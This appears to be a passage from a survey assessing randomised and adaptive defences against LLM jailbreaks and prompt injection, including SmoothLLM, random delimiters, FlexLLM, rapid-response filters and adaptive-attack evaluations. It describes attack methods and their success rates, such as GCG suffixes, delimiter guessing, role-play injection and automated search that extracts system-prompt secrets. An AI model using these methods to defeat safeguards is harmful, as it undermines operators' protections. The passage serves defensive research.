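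The random changes also make harmless requests harder to understand. With q = 5% and 20 copies, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% on Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% on Vicuna. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) criticises this trade-off and proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning instead.

Robey and colleagues argue that the computational burden falls mostly on the attacker, since GCG takes about 256,000 queries to produce one adversarial string and SmoothLLM usually takes at most 20 to answer a prompt. But the attacker can reuse that string, while SmoothLLM needs its extra queries for every request. If it used ten copies of each prompt, a service with a million requests a day would have to run its model nine million more times a day.

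The SmoothLLM paper also tests an adaptive attack. SmoothLLM has no usable gradient, so the attack strings were developed against an approximation of it and then tried on SmoothLLM itself, where they worked no better than ordinary GCG strings. This is only modest evidence of robustness, because many image defences withstood their inventors' adaptive attacks but were later broken by better ones. As with other random defences, an attacker can also keep resending the same prompt until one of the random changes lets it through.

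### Random delimiters

Developers often put markers, or delimiters, around untrusted text and tell the model not to follow instructions between them. If the delimiters never change, an attacker who discovers them can make planted instructions look as if they come from outside the untrusted section. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, proposed drawing a pair of delimiters at random for each request, a method they call Polymorphic Prompt Assembling. They tested 100 pairs against strong attacks, kept the best 20, and had a language model produce variations on them, ending with a list of 84 pairs.

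If the attacker knows the list, the chance of a successful injection is

P = 1/n + (n − 1)/n · p,

where n is the number of pairs and p is the average chance that an attack works despite a wrong guess. With n = 84 and p = 5%, P is about 6.1%. A list of a million pairs would lower it only to 5%, because the other attacks don't depend on guessing the delimiters. The formula also allows one guess per message, although a message has room for several, so it overstates the protection that a short list gives.

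Wang and colleagues tested the method on an assistant that summarises text, sending it each of 1,200 attack texts five times. The attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3. Some types of attack succeeded much more often. Role-play attacks, for example, succeeded a third of the time on Llama 3.

These figures don't show whether choosing delimiters at random helped, because the test didn't compare it with using a single good pair. In a separate test on GPT-3.5 with the same list of delimiters, changing only the wording of the system prompt moved the attacks' success rate from 21% to 95%.

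An attacker can reuse any delimiter pair that the model reveals from a fixed list. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, therefore used the time, a session number and a random number to generate a new pair for every request. In tests on Llama 3.3 with fixed attack texts, one newer attack succeeded 88% of the time against the fixed list and 38% against new pairs, over 100 attempts with each method. On a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate fell from 45% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

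Unpredictability probably doesn't explain the large drop on Llama 3.3. Fresh delimiters reduce the chance of a correct guess from 1/84 to almost zero, which changes the formula's result by only about one percentage point. The attack text was also the same each time, and the model revealed no delimiters in these runs, so the attacker had learned nothing that could go out of date. The drop more likely comes from the design of the new delimiters, which are long and contain the words BEGIN and END. Wang and colleagues had found that both features help. One fixed pair in the new style might have stopped the copied text equally well.

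Small differences between attack texts can matter more than the choice of delimiters. Wang and colleagues reported that attacks that split their instructions into parts succeeded 1.6% of the time on Llama 3.3. Dorzhiev and Liu tested one such attack from the same collection, and it succeeded in 87% of 30 attempts against the original delimiter list and in 13% against fresh delimiters.

Fresh delimiters stop an attacker from reusing leaked ones. One attack got the model to reveal its delimiters every time under both methods, but the fresh ones were useless for the next request. This helps against an attacker who collects delimiters over several requests, though neither paper measured how well such an attacker would do.

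### Varied settings and varied models

A defender who rents a model through an online service can't change its parameters but can usually change how it picks words. The model scores each possible next word and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score / T), where T is the temperature. Other settings restrict the choice to the most likely words.

Suppose a jailbreak raises the score of a compliant opening word to one point above that of a refusing one, and no other words are possible. The model then complies 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. Changing the temperature alters the odds, but the compliant word stays more likely.

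In *FlexLLM*, Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) built a moving-target defence from these settings. It tries many combinations on known harmful requests, gives each a probability based on the results, and draws one for each new request. It also varies the system prompt, using versions that ChatGPT rephrased and that resisted attacks in earlier tests. As printed, the algorithm makes a combination less likely to be drawn if it led to more refusals. A defence should do the opposite, so the published description may contain an error.

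They tested five small open models with four sets of jailbreaks that earlier researchers had prepared. The table gives the average success rate over the four sets.

| Model | One fixed combination | Random combinations | FlexLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 50.5% | 49.0% | 14.5% |
| Vicuna | 11.5% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| Falcon | 10.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Guanaco | 5.0% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

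On four of the five models, choosing settings at random did about as well as keeping them fixed. Most of FlexLLM's advantage therefore seems to come from finding good settings and system prompts in advance, which a defender could do once and then stop changing them. Comparing FlexLLM with the best single combination would have settled this. The figures for Falcon and Guanaco are doubtful, since the paper's main results show no successful attacks on either model even without a defence.

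Chen, Guo and Yan also tried attacks tuned to a model's settings. Tuning raised GCG's success rate on an undefended Dolphin from 6% to 38% but made no difference against FlexLLM, as one would expect if the attacker can't predict or control the settings. However, the main results list the same four success rates for FlexLLM on Dolphin but assign them to different attacks, so at least one of the two tables is probably wrong.

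A service can also switch between whole models. In *Jailbreaker in Jail*, Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) sent each request to eight chatbots, scored the answers for quality and toxicity, and returned one at random from those that scored above a threshold. They tested four jailbreaks. The most effective one got harmful answers from three of the eight chatbots, while the combined system gave no harmful answers and no refusals.

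The scoring step alone can explain this result. Once it has removed every harmful answer, choosing randomly among the rest can't make the system safer, and always returning the best answer would also have had an attack success rate of zero. If the scoring missed some harmful answers, the random choice would sometimes return one. Four jailbreaks are too few to show how often that would happen. The system also has to run eight models for every request.

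### Updating filters after an attack

Random variation changes a defence without using any information about attacks. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposes waiting for new jailbreaks to appear and then quickly blocking similar ones. A language model first summarises the strategy behind an observed jailbreak and writes many more examples of it. The defender then uses these, along with ordinary requests, to update the system in one of five ways:

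- write text patterns that match the attack;
- retrain the guard model, a separate model that screens requests;
- show the guard model some examples without retraining it;
- add a defensive instruction to the prompt;
- compare numerical representations of new requests with those of known attacks.

Several of these methods greatly reduced the success of jailbreaks that used the observed strategies, and they tended to work better with more examples. When the defender retrains the guard model, the method adjusts the model's threshold to keep the overall refusal rate the same. Otherwise, the filter could appear to improve just by blocking more legitimate requests.

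Writing more examples extends the protection from copied texts to new wordings of the same strategy. The first uses of a new strategy still get through, and someone has to notice them. If people use a new jailbreak 200 times an hour and the update takes six hours, about 1,200 uses happen before the update. An attacker who needs only one answer has succeeded by then, but the update limits what others can gain by copying the text. Unlike the image defences that adapt without labels, this one learns from inputs that the defender knows to be attacks.

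Two recent systems try to automate such changes. *EvoDefense* (2026) uses a guard model to write instructions that steer the protected model, and reports better results on seven models than earlier defences of its kind. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) argues that defences that stay fixed after deployment adapt poorly to new attacks.

### Attackers who write new texts

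The strongest evidence about adaptive attackers comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve defences, and for most of these, earlier tests with ready-made attacks had reported attack success rates near zero. Their automated attackers proposed a text, scored the response, kept what worked and tried again. One version trained the attacking model itself, giving it 32 sessions of five attempts for each target. The table shows how often the adaptive attacks succeeded.

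| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Special instructions or delimiters | 3 | Over 95% |
| Training on earlier attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| Separate model that detects attacks | 4 | 71% for one, over 90% for three |
| Secret test hidden from the attacker | 2 | 76–95% for one, every attempt for the other |

Over 500 people also competed to defeat some of the defences, and together they beat every challenge. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every case.

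None of the twelve defences varied its prompts, settings or models over time. The two with secret tests come closest, because they depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. One of them, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute task and looks for actions that appear in both runs. An automated search succeeded against it 76% of the time without being told about the defence, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked. Changing a secret more often doesn't help against attacks that succeed without knowing it, but Nasr and colleagues did not test MELON with a hidden task that keeps changing.

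Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, gave the attacker much more time. They put three secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters turned off, and had a second copy of the model try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round and used the responses to plan the next round. Each response scored 0.3 for every secret it revealed, plus smaller amounts for other parts of the system prompt. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a critical leak.

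| Defence | Rounds until a critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Fixed delimiters | 84 |
| Stated priority for the system prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Filtering the output | None in 500 |
| All of these combined | None in 500 |
| All combined except the output filter | None in 500 |

The ninth configuration, with no defence, leaked everything within 25 rounds. All nine configurations were static, so the results don't directly measure the effect of random delimiters or varied system prompts. They do show that a short test can be misleading, because none of the defences in the table had a critical leak in the first 25 rounds, and those that eventually broke usually did so suddenly after a long run of failed attacks.

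The output filter is ordinary program code that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. The two configurations that included it leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. Deep and colleagues attribute this to the filter being fixed code, whose behaviour an attacker's prompt cannot change. However, their scoring also looked for exact matches, so a secret that the model revealed in altered form could pass the filter without counting as a leak. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences.

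The combination without the filter leaked small parts of the system prompt in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its worst score was 0.1, too low to include even one secret. That is better than you would expect from the paper's conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. Output filtering is easier for protecting secrets than for stopping jailbreaks, because the defender can list the exact secrets to block but not every harmful answer.

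To find out whether variation slows such an attacker, researchers would have to run the same search against two versions of a defence, one that keeps its best prompt and settings and one that draws from equally good alternatives. The attacker should know how the second version's draws work and be allowed to send the same message repeatedly. If the attacker takes longer to break the second version, the variation has disrupted the search. Testing the successful messages on newly drawn prompts and settings would then show whether the attacker had exploited details of particular prompts or found an argument that works on all of them.
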